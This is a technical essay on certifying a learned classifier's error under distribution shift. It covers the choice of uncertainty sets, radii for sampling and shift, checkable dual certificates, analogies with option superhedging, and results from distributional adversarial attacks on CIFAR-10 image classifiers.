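*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a simple example of the problem with ignoring structure. An outcome c equals an input z plus random noise, and in deployment the average input rises by s. This is a covariate shift, but it also raises the average of c by s. A ball around the joint distribution therefore needs a radius of √2 × s to contain the shift. If the ball uses the Wasserstein distance, it also contains distributions in which z does not change and c alone rises by √2 × s. A certifier who uses this ball must accept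 a weaker guarantee to cover a large conditional shift that, by assumption, cannot happen.

The smaller bound is guaranteed only if the shift is of the assumed kind. Cauchois and colleagues argue that pure covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than more general shifts, especially when unobserved factors influence the data, so they use unstructured balls. In the three-group example, the 17% bound fails if a new camera also makes the inputs in group A harder to classify.

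### Moving the data

A camera that makes every image slightly darker may produce images that the source never contained. Every KL ball then excludes the shift, even if the classifier handles the darker images well. A Wasserstein ball can include it, because the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the data move. With a radius of 0.01, all the data can move by 0.01, or 1% of the data can move by 1.

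The Wasserstein bound depends on both the source error and how close the correctly classified inputs are to inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 10% of inputs are classified correctly but lie at a distance of 0.1 from an error, and that all other correct inputs are farther away. Moving that 10% to the errors uses up a radius of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and raises the error from 4.4% to 14.4%. For losses that change gradually, Kuhn and colleagues give a simpler bound, which is the source loss plus the radius times the fastest rate at which the loss can change. This simpler bound doesn't apply to 0/1 error, which jumps between its two values and so has no such rate.

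The certifier must also decide how to measure distance, which is hard for X-rays and harder for written questions. The measure must also assign a distance to changing the correct answer. If that distance is infinite, the guarantee covers only shifts in which each input keeps its correct answer as it moves. If it is 0.1, a radius of 0.01 is enough to change the correct answers for 10% of the data.

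Wasserstein balls are poorly suited to large changes in population. Suppose images in group C lie at a distance of 5 from those in group A. Raising C's share from 2% to 20% and reducing A's by the same amount means moving 18% of the data by 5, which requires a radius of 0.9. But a ball of that size also contains distributions in which every image moves by 0.9, which might be enough to make the model wrong on all of them.

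*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using two numbers, ε and ρ. Its Lévy–Prokhorov set contains every distribution reachable by moving each data point by at most ε and then replacing at most a share ρ of the data with anything. If ε is zero, the set is a total variation ball. If ρ is zero, no input can move farther than ε, the usual assumption in work on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error). Covering the rise in C's share now requires a ρ of 0.18, but ε can stay small.

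For a classifier, the largest error rate over this set is ρ plus the share of source inputs that lie within ε of an error. If 6% of source inputs lie that close, counting those that are already errors, and ρ is 5%, the bound is 11%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of set to plan safe movements for autonomous systems. For 90% coverage with a ρ of 5%, it sets the prediction set's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th, then adds the largest change in score that a move of ε can cause. For Lévy–Prokhorov shifts, Long and colleagues derive thresholds that also satisfy their two-level guarantee.

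### From plausible causes to a set

None of these papers gives a general procedure for choosing a shape, but their results suggest one. The certifier first lists what could plausibly change between testing and deployment, such as the mix of users, the equipment, the kinds of request or the definition of a correct answer. The certifier then finds a shape that contains every change on the list.

| Shape | Example of a shift it can contain | Example of a shift it excludes | New inputs allowed? |
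|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed averages | Same average document length, but more very long documents | A rise in the average length | Yes |
| Fixed marginals | More elderly patients examined with the portable scanner | A rise in the share of elderly patients | Only new combinations |
| Group reweighting | More inputs from group C | A higher error rate within group C | No |
| Likelihood ratio cap | Use by one large subpopulation only | A very rare group that becomes common | No |
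| Total variation | A few entirely new inputs | A slight darkening of every image | Yes |
| KL or chi-square, deployment relative to source | Moderate changes in the frequency of many kinds of input | A few entirely new inputs | No |
| Wasserstein | A slight darkening of every image | A large change in population | Yes |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | A slight darkening of every image and a few entirely new inputs | A drastic change to most images | Yes |

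Several changes may happen at once, and a separate set for each change does not cover the combination. For example, a bound for a new mix of users and another for darker images do not cover a new mix of users sending darker images. The certifier needs a set that allows both changes together.

After choosing the set, the certifier computes the worst distribution in it and checks whether that distribution could occur. For the KL ball with a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution makes every error about 3.7 times as common and every correct answer about 0.88 times as common. The error rate rises from 2% to 8% in group A, from 20% to 51% in group B and from 50% to 81% in group C. If the only change on the list is a different mix of groups, it couldn't produce this distribution, and group reweighting is a better choice. If the list includes a new camera that makes every group harder to classify,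 the distribution may be realistic.

If the worst case in the set is implausible, the bound is higher than it needs to be but still true. Leaving out a plausible shift is more serious because the bound may then be false, so it is worth constructing an example of each change on the list and checking that it lies inside the set. A certifier should remove distributions from the set only with evidence against them that would be just as convincing if the system had already passed.

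### Distributions just outside the set

A guarantee can also fail abruptly at the edge of the set. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) gives the example of a seller who knows only the median amount that buyers are willing to pay. If the median is 100 and the seller charges 100, at least half of the buyers accept, so the seller earns at least 50 per buyer on average, which is the best guarantee available. But if half of the buyers would pay nothing and the other half would pay 99.99, the median is very slightly below 100 and the seller earns nothing.

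Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if it still holds approximately for every distribution close enough to the set it covers. A distribution is close if moving its probability short distances turns it into one in the set. A guarantee is always robust when the payoff varies continuously with the unknown quantity, but a 0/1 error jumps between its two values, so a certifier who uses one has to check whether the chosen set makes the guarantee robust.

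They prove that some sets, including Wasserstein balls and, under mild conditions, sets defined by the averages of continuous quantities, give robust guarantees for any bounded payoff. This is because changing a tiny share of the probability can bring a nearby distribution inside the set, with little effect on a bounded payoff. If the average amount that buyers would pay is slightly too low, raising it for a few buyers corrects it, but if the median is slightly too low, as in the example, half of the buyers have to change. Some balls based on the Prokhorov distance also fail to give these guarantees. Statistical divergences such as KL have a related weakness, because they treat two distributions concentrated on neighbouring values as infinitely far apart.

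The proposed remedy is to choose a suitable distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, add every distribution within a small radius of the original set, and recalculate the guarantee. The new guarantee is robust and changes continuously as the radius grows.

The remedy can also change which decision is best. In one example, a seller knows that every buyer would pay between 0.5 and 1, and wants to limit regret, the revenue lost by not charging each buyer the most they would pay. The best rule picks a price at random, with a 31% chance of charging exactly 0.5. Its regret is never more than 0.35 within the assumed range, but jumps to 0.5 for a buyer who would pay just under 0.5. The corrected rule spreads that 31% chance over a range of prices below 0.5.

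Someone certifying a finished system cannot change its decisions and can only recalculate the bound. Suppose a document classifier has an error rate of at most 5% on files of every size up to 10 megabytes but fails on all larger files. If the uncertainty set contains every distribution of files up to 10 megabytes, the bound is 5%. Adding a tiny Wasserstein radius raises the bound to 100%, because the set then includes distributions in which every file is just over the limit. To lower the bound, the certifier needs evidence that few files come close to 10 megabytes, or a new version of the classifier that can read larger ones.

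## Setting how large a shift the guarantee covers

The radius of an uncertainty set has to allow for two errors. The certifier knows the source distribution only through a finite sample, so the radius needs a sampling allowance. The deployment distribution will differ from the source, so the radius also needs a shift allowance. More source data can reduce only the sampling allowance, but the two are easy to merge into one number because both make the set larger.

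Suppose the 4.4% error rate of the classifier with groups A, B and C comes from 440 errors in 10,000 test inputs. The certifier can then be 95% confident that the source error is at most about 4.8%. With a million test inputs and the same error rate, this upper limit would fall to about 4.43%. But the certifier can't tell from either sample whether group C will make up 2% or 20% of inputs next year.

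Most guarantees for distributionally robust methods allow only for sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* points out that these guarantees let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, which protects against overfitting but not against a lasting shift. It adds that reliable learning is generally impossible without outside information about the shift.

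### Estimating a superhedging price from past returns

Option sellers face both errors too. Obłój and Wiesel (2021), in *Robust Estimation of Superhedging Prices*, study how to estimate the superhedging price from past returns. The simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which treats the returns seen so far as the only possible ones and finds the cheapest superhedge for them. They prove that this estimate converges to the true price as the sample grows if the process behind the returns is stable over time, with no trends, structural breaks or seasonal patterns.

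The plug-in estimate is never too high, because a hedge that covers every possible return also covers the observed ones, but it is often too low. The earlier stock costs 100 and can end at 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140, and the call costs 20 to superhedge. If each of the two extreme returns has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 250 returns has a 61% chance of containing neither, and the estimate is then 10 (assuming that the three ordinary returns all appear). If one extreme appears, the estimate rises to 13.33. The sample has only a 5% chance of containing both extremes, which would make the estimate correct.

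The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Without the two extreme returns the true price would be 10, so changing 0.2% of the probability doubles it. Obłój and Wiesel prove that every estimator that converges to the true price has this sensitivity, unless the price is already as high as it would be if any return were possible. They also prove that, for bounded payouts that change gradually, no sample size makes such an estimator reliably high enough for every distribution, because there is always some distribution with an extreme return too rare to have appeared in the sample.

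A guarantee on a learned system's expected loss is less exposed to rare events than a superhedge is. If the loss from a wrong answer is at most 1, inputs that make up 0.1% of the total can add at most 0.001 to the expected loss. A guarantee that must hold for every input is as hard to give as a superhedge, because one rare input can violate it.

To avoid underestimating the price, the seller can consider more distributions than the sample alone suggests. In one version, each observed return may move by up to a small distance. The resulting price estimate converges to the true price from above, but only if the possible returns fill a bounded range and their probability density stays between 1/a and a across it, for a known number a. For a single stock, the distance is a × N^(−1/4), where N is the number of returns. If a is 2, each return may still move by 20 percentage points after 10,000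 observations.

A second version needs weaker assumptions and starts from a Wasserstein ball of radius ε_N around the observed returns. The ball alone is too permissive, because even a tiny one contains distributions under which every return is possible. Obłój and Wiesel therefore allow only martingale measures whose likelihood ratio to some distribution in the ball is at most k_N. Each distribution in the ball puts probability at most ε_N/D on returns at a distance of D or more from every observed return, so an allowed martingale measure puts at most k_N × ε_N/D there. As the sample grows, ε_N shrinks and k_N rises, but slowly enough that their product goes to zero. The estimate then converges to the true price for suitably smooth payouts. If martingale measures with a bounded likelihood ratio are enough to reach the true price, the estimate is also at or above it for large samples. A third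 version replaces the ball with a penalty and also works for payouts that jump, but calculating it directly takes a lot of computing power and is unstable.

The same paper considers a seller who doubts that the past distribution will continue. This seller uses a radius of ε + ε_N, where ε allows for shift and ε_N for sampling error, and keeps the cap on the likelihood ratio roughly fixed. As data accumulate, ε_N shrinks to zero, and the estimate converges to the highest price over a ball of radius ε around the past distribution. The shift allowance ε does not shrink, and the seller has to choose it on other grounds.

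### Sampling error in many dimensions

For images, the general theory gives a sampling allowance that hardly shrinks at all. Bai and colleagues use the result that the expected Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of N points from it is at most

K × N^(−1/n),

where n is the number of dimensions and K is a constant that depends on n. The rate is slow because it takes a huge number of points to fill a space with many dimensions. Placing a point within a distance s of every location in an n-dimensional cube takes roughly (1/s)^n points.

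Bai and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, in their experiments. It has 50,000 training images, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so each image has 3,072 dimensions.

| Dimensions | N^(−1/n) for 50,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 3,072 | 0.996 |

In 3,072 dimensions, the bound is only 0.4% lower with 50,000 images than with one. Halving it would take 2^3072 images, a number with 925 digits. Real photographs occupy a small part of this space, so the true distance may shrink faster, but the general result doesn't account for that.

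Someone certifying a finished classifier can avoid the problem by working with scores instead of images. Each image yields a single loss or confidence score, so the sample is one-dimensional, and the certifier can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, as Obłój and Wiesel do for the returns of a single stock. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the inequality gives the share of scores below any threshold to within 1.4 percentage points, however many pixels the images have. But the radius now limits how far the scores move rather than the images. A slight change in the images could move the scores a long way, so the certifier needs a separate argument to connect the two.

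Restricting the loss functions also allows a smaller ball. A ball that contains the true distribution is safe for every loss function, but a certifier only needs the worst-case loss over the ball to be at least the true loss for each predictor under consideration. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, a radius proportional to 1/√N achieves this for linear models. The paper's own bounds for shifted environments have a sampling term of the same order if the data lie in a bounded region. For 50,000 examples, 1/√N is about 0.0045.

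### Evidence for the shift allowance

In *Conservative Delta Hedging*, Mykland (1997) describes estimating a stock's current volatility as intricate but well posed, but calls predicting its future volatility "a nightmare", because simple models describe the world badly and complex ones need more data than exist. The paper recommends a cautious prediction of the total price variation over the option's life. The seller of a call starts with enough cash to cover that predicted total, then subtracts the variation from it as it occurs. If the interest rate is known, the stock never jumps and the variation stays within the predicted total, the hedge covers the call no matter when the variation occurs.

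A 95% limit on the total gives a much lower price than a 95% limit on the volatility at every moment, as in Avellaneda and colleagues' band. Likewise, a certifier who promises an average over a year can limit group C's share of the year's inputs instead of its share on the worst day.

The budget can come from a prediction set for the future variation. *Financial options and statistical prediction intervals* (Mykland, 2003) shows that the seller can build the hedge as if the set were certain to contain the outcome. If the true probability that the set contains the outcome is 95%, the hedge works with at least that probability.

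*Combining statistical intervals and market prices* (Mykland, 2019) uses a model fitted to daily prices to give upper limits for the volatility of the S&P 500 over one year. The last column below gives the Black–Scholes price of the one-year call from the volatility-band example, with the index at 100.

| Probability that volatility stays within the limit | Upper limit | Cost of covering the call |
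|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 6.69 |
| 80% | 18.7% | 7.45 |
| 90% | 20.2% | 8.04 |
| 95% | 21.7% | 8.64 |
| 99% | 25.7% | 10.22 |

Raising the probability from 50% to 90% costs 1.35, and raising it from 90% to 99% costs another 2.18. But these probabilities also come from a model, and the limits assume that volatility starts at its long-run average and keeps behaving as the fitted model implies. At a constant volatility of 30%, the call costs 11.92, so even a seller who prepared for the 99% limit would fall short.

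A prediction set for the deployment distribution would work the same way. If the set contains the deployment distribution with 95% probability, and the sampling allowance fails at most 5% of the time, the bound holds with at least 90% probability. The certifier still needs evidence to build the set.

One way to set the size of the shift is to use past shifts between sites or periods. Suppose a certifier measures the distance from the source distribution to each of 19 other hospitals. If a new hospital is like another random draw from the same population, there is at most a 5% chance that it lies farther away than all 19. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) similarly sets a radius for forecasts close to a high quantile of the forecast errors under current conditions, then tunes it to improve decisions. A certifier should skip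 the tuning, because the tuned radius may no longer cover the stated share of errors. Past shifts also don't include kinds of change that have never happened, and the certifier can measure conditional shift only with correct answers from the other sites, as well as inputs.

Unlabelled deployment inputs are easier to collect and more current. The certifier can train a second classifier to distinguish them from source inputs. If this classifier is right 60% of the time on a balanced mix of new examples, the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at least about 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so this figure is not a safe upper limit. The estimate also leaves out conditional shift, which may not change the input distribution.

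A small labelled sample from deployment can directly measure conditional shift. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses fresh labelled data to correct a forecast before drawing a ball of distributions around it. The method records where each outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If 70% of outcomes fell below the predicted median, the correction moves probability downwards until 70% of it lies below that point. The ball's radius then has to cover only the error that remains in the correction, so it can shrink as labelled data accumulate.

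This method assumes that the labelled examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so it does not cover later changes. A small sample is also weak evidence about rare errors. If a system answers 100 out of 100 deployment inputs correctly, the certifier can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3%.

Experts can set limits where no data exist, including limits on conditional shift. Mykland lists "intelligent guesswork" alongside statistical methods as a source of prediction regions. However, experts may be overconfident. They may also know the direction of a shift better than its size. For example, a planner may expect demand to rise but be unable to tell by how much.

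*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* examines a method for this situation called robust satisficing, which doesn't need a radius. The planner picks a reference loss τ, and the method finds the decision with the smallest k for which

expected loss ≤ τ + k × (distance from the source distribution)

under every distribution. This can work better than distributionally robust optimisation when the planner knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. If the size is known and the direction is not, distributionally robust optimisation has the advantage.

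### Shifts with unpredictable timing

A certifier may know exactly what kind of shift to expect and still be unable to predict its size. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies an environment that alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime. A predictor's error is then a weighted average of its errors in the two regimes, so

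future error − training error = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error).

If the error is 5% in calm periods and 25% in a crisis, a rise in the crisis share from 10% to 40% adds 6 percentage points to the average error.

When the training data contain no crisis, some extra error is unavoidable. Poudel proves this with two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods. Suppose that in a crisis, a new kind of input makes up 40% of cases, and the correct answer to it is always yes in one world and always no in the other. A learner cannot tell from calm data which world is real, so in at least one of them it must expect to get at least half of the new inputs wrong. If the chance of a crisis is 10%, the new inputs make up 4% of future cases, and the extra error is at least 2 percentage points, however much calm data the learner has.

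Poudel also derives a minimum cost of certification. A certificate that holds for every crisis probability consistent with the data must exceed the observed error plus the sampling allowance by at least

(|chance of a crisis − observed crisis share| − sampling error in that share) × Δ,

where Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the class of predictors can tell the regimes apart. With more data the sampling error shrinks, but the rest of the cost remains. This result makes sense only as a worst case over the whole class. For a particular predictor with the same error in both regimes, Poudel's own identity gives a gap of zero. A certifier who has measured the predictor's error during a crisis may therefore be able to certify a lower figure.

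To test the theory, Poudel trained five kinds of model to predict the daily direction of ten stock indices between 2000 and 2025. Each test used eight years for training and the next two for evaluation. The penalty was the difference in crisis share multiplied by an estimate of Δ. Its correlation with the size of the change in error was 0.729 when it was calculated from the actual crisis share of the two evaluation years. When that share was forecast from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

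Poudel's appendix gives a correlation of 0.716 for the training-only penalty on synthetic data, which would mean a fall to 0.084 on real data. But the main text gives the same 0.716 for the penalty that uses the actual future crisis share. The fall from 0.729 to 0.084, both on real data, is therefore the safer comparison.

Recognising a crisis was easy, since a classifier could separate calm days from crisis days with about 96% accuracy. Poudel attributes the failure to the small number of regime changes in the training years. Under the paper's formula for effective sample size, eight years of data, or about 2,000 trading days, count as only 8 nearly independent blocks if a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day and a crisis day has a 3% chance of being followed by a calm one.

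### Reporting the bound as a curve

If the evidence does not support a single radius, the certifier can report the bound for a range of radii and mark the radius at which the bound reaches the largest acceptable loss. This rule is an inference from the two theories, but parts of it already exist. Mykland's limits for the S&P 500 give the cost of the hedge at several levels of coverage, and Poudel suggests testing a predictor under hypothetical crisis probabilities.

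Suppose the certifier sets the acceptable error of the three-group classifier at 10% before computing the curve. Group B stays at 8% of inputs, and C's share grows as A's shrinks. With the observed error rates, the total error is 3.44% + 0.48 × (C's share). But only 200 of the 10,000 test inputs come from C, so its error rate of 50% is uncertain. The error rates of A, B and C are at most about 2.3%, 23% and 58%, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold together.

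| Share of inputs from C | Error at the observed rates | Bound with the sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 15.1% |

The bound reaches 10% when C's share is just under 11%, or just under 14% without the sampling allowance. Testing more inputs from C could raise the threshold from 11% towards 14%, but it would not show whether C's share will stay below either figure. To judge that, the certifier can compare the curve with the evidence about past shifts. If C's share never exceeded 7% at 19 comparable sites, the classifier has some margin. If it reached 15% at one of them, the certifier should not approve the classifier for a site that might resemble that one.

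This curve assumes that error rates within the groups stay the same, so conditional shift has to be allowed for separately. If every group's error rate may rise by up to d percentage points, the bound rises by d. When C makes up 5% of inputs, the bound is 6.7%, about 3 points below a 10% limit. The certificate could then guarantee an error of at most 10% as long as C makes up no more than 5% of inputs and no group's error rate rises by more than 3 points.

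Every point on the curve has to be a valid bound, so extrapolating from small radii is risky. Bai and colleagues estimate how much accuracy an image classifier keeps as the radius grows, using an approximation that is reliable only for small radii. When they let every colour value in an image change by up to 8/255 of its range, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under actual attacks. A certifier relying on such a curve could place the crossing at too large a radius and approve a system that fails at a smaller one.

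## Computing a bound that others can check

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a certifier cannot calculate the expected loss under each one. The certifier can instead look for an inequality that holds in every case the system might meet. Averaging that inequality bounds the expected loss under all the distributions.

### One inequality for every distribution

Let ℓ(z) be the loss in case z, and let g₁, …, g_k be instruments. Suppose that the expectation of each g_j is at most c_j under every distribution in the uncertainty set. The certifier looks for a constant a and nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_k such that

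ℓ(z) ≤ a + w₁g₁(z) + … + w_k g_k(z) for every case z.

Take any distribution Q in the set and average both sides. The left side becomes the expected loss. On the right, the expectation of each g_j is at most c_j, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ a + w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k.

This proves the bound for every Q in the set. The right-hand side of the first inequality is called a dual certificate because finding the lowest bound of this kind is the dual problem. If the certifier also knows a lower limit for an instrument's expectation, the instrument's weight can be negative, just as a trader can sell an option as well as buy it.

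Suppose the three-group classifier's error rates stay at 2%, 20% and 50%, and give each input a difficulty score of 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. The average score is 0.12 in the source data, and the certifier has evidence that it will be at most 0.4 in deployment. The inequality

error ≤ 0.02 + 0.24 × score

holds in all three groups, so the expected error is at most 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 11.6%.

No valid bound can be lower, because a deployment with 80% of inputs from A and 20% from C has an average score of exactly 0.4 and an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. The worst mix contains nothing from B because the inequality's limit on B's error rate is 6 percentage points above the actual rate.

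Other weights also give certificates:

| Right-hand side | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 + 0.30 × score | 2% | 32% | 62% | 14% |
| 0.02 + 0.24 × score | 2% | 26% | 50% | 11.6% |
| 0.02 + 0.18 × score | 2% | 20% | 38% | Invalid |

The first three rows all give valid bounds, and optimisation only searches for the lowest. If the optimiser stops early, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. The last row would give 9.2%, but its value in C is below the 50% error rate there, so the inequality fails. A reader can find this mistake without knowing how the weights were chosen.

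A computer can do the same check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives three conditions for accepting a certificate built from linear constraints. No multiplier may be negative, the weighted sum of the constraints must reproduce the quantity in question, and the weighted sum of their limits must not exceed the claimed bound. If A, B and C now stand for the groups' shares of the inputs, the 11.6% certificate looks like this:

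| Constraint | Multiplier | Multiplier × limit |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C ≤ 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B + 2C ≤ 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| −B ≤ 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The multiplied left sides add up to the expected error, 0.02A + 0.20B + 0.50C, and the last column adds up to 0.116.

The check covers the arithmetic but not the evidence behind it. If the certifier replaces the observed error rates with the 95% upper limits from the previous section (2.3%, 23% and 58%), the bound rises to 13.4%. The limits on the instruments can also contradict each other. If the certifier also assumed that at least 25% of inputs come from C, the average score would have to be at least 0.5, and no mix would meet both limits. Any bound, even 0%, would then hold because no distribution could violate it. A certificate should therefore include at least one distribution that meets all the limits, such as the mix of 80% A and 20%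 C for the original limits.

### Semi-static hedging

In financial terms, the 11.6% certificate consists of 0.02 in cash and 0.24 units of a contract that pays the score, bought once and held. Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner (2011), in *Model-Independent Bounds for Option Prices*, use the same argument for claims that depend on a stock's price at several dates. Their seller buys options at the start and holds them, but also trades the stock between dates. This combination is a semi-static hedge. With two dates, it covers the claim if

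u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + Δ(s₁) × (s₂ − s₁) ≥ payout for all prices s₁ and s₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the payouts of the options and Δ(s₁) is the number of shares held between the dates. Trading gains again average to zero under a martingale measure, so the market price of the options bounds the claim's expected payout under every such measure that agrees with the option prices.

Consider a claim that pays (s₂ − s₁)², the square of the price change between the two dates. It has an exact hedge, because

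(s₂ − s₁)² = s₂² − s₁² − 2s₁(s₂ − s₁).

The seller buys a contract that pays s₂², sells one that pays s₁², and shorts 2s₁ shares between the two dates. A trader can build both contracts from calls at every strike. If the contracts cost 10,500 and 10,200 respectively, the claim is worth exactly 300 under every model that matches those prices. Suppose the stock is at 110 on the first date and 95 on the second. The contracts lose 12,100 − 9,025 = 3,075 and the short position of 220 shares gains 3,300, leaving 225, which is the 15² that the seller owes on the claim.

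Most claims have no exact hedge, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that the lowest hedging cost still equals the largest expected payout. Their proof requires option prices at every strike and at least one martingale measure that agrees with them. The payout must also grow no faster than linearly with the stock prices and take the higher value wherever it jumps. Some martingale measure then attains the largest expected payout. There may be no single cheapest hedge, but the seller can get as close to the lowest cost as they like with cash, stock and a finite number of calls. Similarly, a certifier can stop at a certificate that is within a small tolerance of the best one, because that certificate is already valid.

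### When the best certificate is too high

The averaging argument shows that a certificate is never below the true worst case, but even the best certificate can be above it. The difference is called a duality gap. *Model-free Superhedging Duality* (Burzoni, Frittelli and Maggis, 2016) gives an example, simplified below.

A stock costs 1. A traded option pays only if the stock ends strictly between 2 and 4, and its payout rises from 0 at a price of 2 to 1 at 3, then falls back to 0 at 4. This option costs nothing, so every model that agrees with its price gives zero probability to final prices strictly between 2 and 4. A second claim pays 1 if the stock ends in that range, so its expected payout is 0 under every such model.

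Hedging the second claim on every path costs 1/2. The free options pay almost nothing if the stock ends just above 2, however many the seller holds. With x in cash and h shares, the seller needs x ≥ 0 in case the stock falls to 0, and x + 2h ≥ 1 in case it ends just above 2. Averaging the two inequalities gives x + h ≥ 1/2, and x + h is the cost of the hedge. Holding half a share and no cash hedges the claim at this cost.

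Burzoni and colleagues close the gap by requiring the hedge to work only on paths that have positive probability under some martingale measure. In the example, this removes the final prices between 2 and 4, and the cost falls to 0. But the lower cost depends on the option's price being exactly zero. If the price were even slightly positive, a model could put nearly half the probability just above 2, and the largest expected payout would jump to about 1/2.

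The same thing can happen with a learned system. Suppose a classifier misreads every file that is even slightly damaged, and the certifier assumes that the average damage is exactly zero. Damaged files then have zero probability, so they cannot raise the expected error. But no fixed multiple of the damage reaches 1 on every damaged file, because the damage can be arbitrarily small. If the certificate's inequality must hold for all files, the best bound is therefore 100%, which is vacuous. Requiring the inequality only for undamaged files closes the gap. If the average damage could be 0.001, however, every file might have damage of 0.001, and 100% would be the true worst case. A certifier who finds such a gap should check how firmly the evidence rules out the excluded cases.

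### Bounds from test losses alone

For sets that only reweight the source data, the certifier can calculate a bound from a list of test losses. Take a likelihood ratio cap of κ. For any number a,

ℓ ≤ a + max(ℓ − a, 0).

The last term is never negative, so its average in deployment is at most κ times its average in the source data. This gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ a + κ × E_P[max(ℓ − a, 0)],

where P is the source distribution. Every choice of a gives a valid bound. Suppose an error costs 1 in groups A and B and 10 in group C, and κ is 50. With a = 0 the bound is 50 × 0.134 = 6.7. With a = 1, only the errors in C count, and the bound is 1 + 50 × 0.01 × 9 = 5.5. This is the exact worst case, in which the costliest 2% of the source data makes up the whole deployment.

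A similar bound holds for a KL ball of radius r. For any t > 0,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (r + ln E_P[exp(tℓ)]) / t.

To prove it, let P_t be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(tℓ). The KL divergence of Q relative to P_t equals

KL(Q relative to P) − t × E_Q[ℓ] + ln E_P[exp(tℓ)].

Because a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the bound. For a source error of 4.4% and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 17.3% at t = 1 and 17.4% at t = 2, and it is lowest at t = 1.43, where it is 16.1%.

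Neither calculation requires knowing how the system works, so both are as easy for a large neural network as for a small one. The certifier must still allow for sampling error, and κ multiplies that allowance. With κ at 5, raising the source error from the observed 4.4% to its 95% upper limit of 4.8% raises the bound from 22% to 24%. Like the sets, these bounds do not cover new inputs.

### The Wasserstein dual

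A Wasserstein ball can contain new inputs, and the certifier has to consider how the system would handle them. Let d(z, z′) be the distance between a source case z and a deployment case z′. For any λ ≥ 0, define

φ(z) = the largest value of ℓ(z′) − λ × d(z, z′) over all z′.

This is the worst loss reachable from z after paying a penalty of λ for each unit of distance. By definition,

ℓ(z′) ≤ φ(z) + λ × d(z, z′) for every pair z and z′.

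If Q is within a distance r of P, some plan turns P into Q by moving the data an average distance of r. (If no plan achieves the minimum exactly, some plan comes as close as necessary.) Averaging the inequality over the pairs in this plan gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[φ] + λ × r.

The distance moved acts as a hedging instrument with a known limit of r. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites several proofs that, under suitable assumptions, the bound from the best choice of λ equals the worst case.

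In an earlier example, the source error was 4.4%, another 10% of inputs lay at a distance of 0.1 from an error, and the rest were farther away. With λ = 10, φ is 1 for inputs that are already errors, 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 for correct inputs at a distance of 0.1, and 0 for inputs farther away. At a radius of 0.01, the bound is 4.4% + 10 × 0.01 = 14.4%, which matches the worst case found earlier. With λ = 20, the certificate is still valid, but the bound is 24.4%.

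Calculating φ is the hard part. A computer can easily maximise a concave function, which has a single peak, by moving uphill until it can go no higher. But a neural network's loss can have many peaks, and even a small photograph has thousands of colour values to vary. If the search stops at a lower peak, the calculated φ is too small and the "bound" may be false. An adversarial attack is a search of this kind. It finds one distribution in the uncertainty set and the error rate there, so the worst-case error rate is at least that high but could be higher.

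### What attacks have found

In 2023, Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs to attack image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist small changes to images. A pointwise attack may change each colour value in each image by at most 8/255 of its range. Their distributional attack instead limits the average change across images, measured as the root mean square, so it can leave some images alone and change others more. Average accuracy was 57.66% under the strongest pointwise attack and 45.46% under the distributional one.

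The distributional attack beat the pointwise attack only with a suitable loss function. With two standard losses it lowered average accuracy only to 61.32% and 79.00%, even though its uncertainty set contains every shift available to the pointwise attack, which reached 57.66%. It reached 45.46% with a loss that excludes images the network already gets wrong, so the attack does not use its budget on them.

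Le and colleagues later searched the same kind of set more thoroughly. Their method looks for the nearest error to each correctly classified image, then solves a linear programme to decide which images to move. For one CIFAR-10 network, the 2023 attack had left accuracy at 46.71%, and the new attack reduced it to 25.19%. A certifier who had treated the earlier figure as a guarantee would have overstated the worst-case accuracy by at least 21 percentage points. The lowest accuracies they found for this network were:

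| What is limited to 8/255 | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|
| No change allowed | 84.59% |
| Change to each image | 55.54% |
| Root mean square change across images | 25.19% |
| Average change across images | 12.89% |

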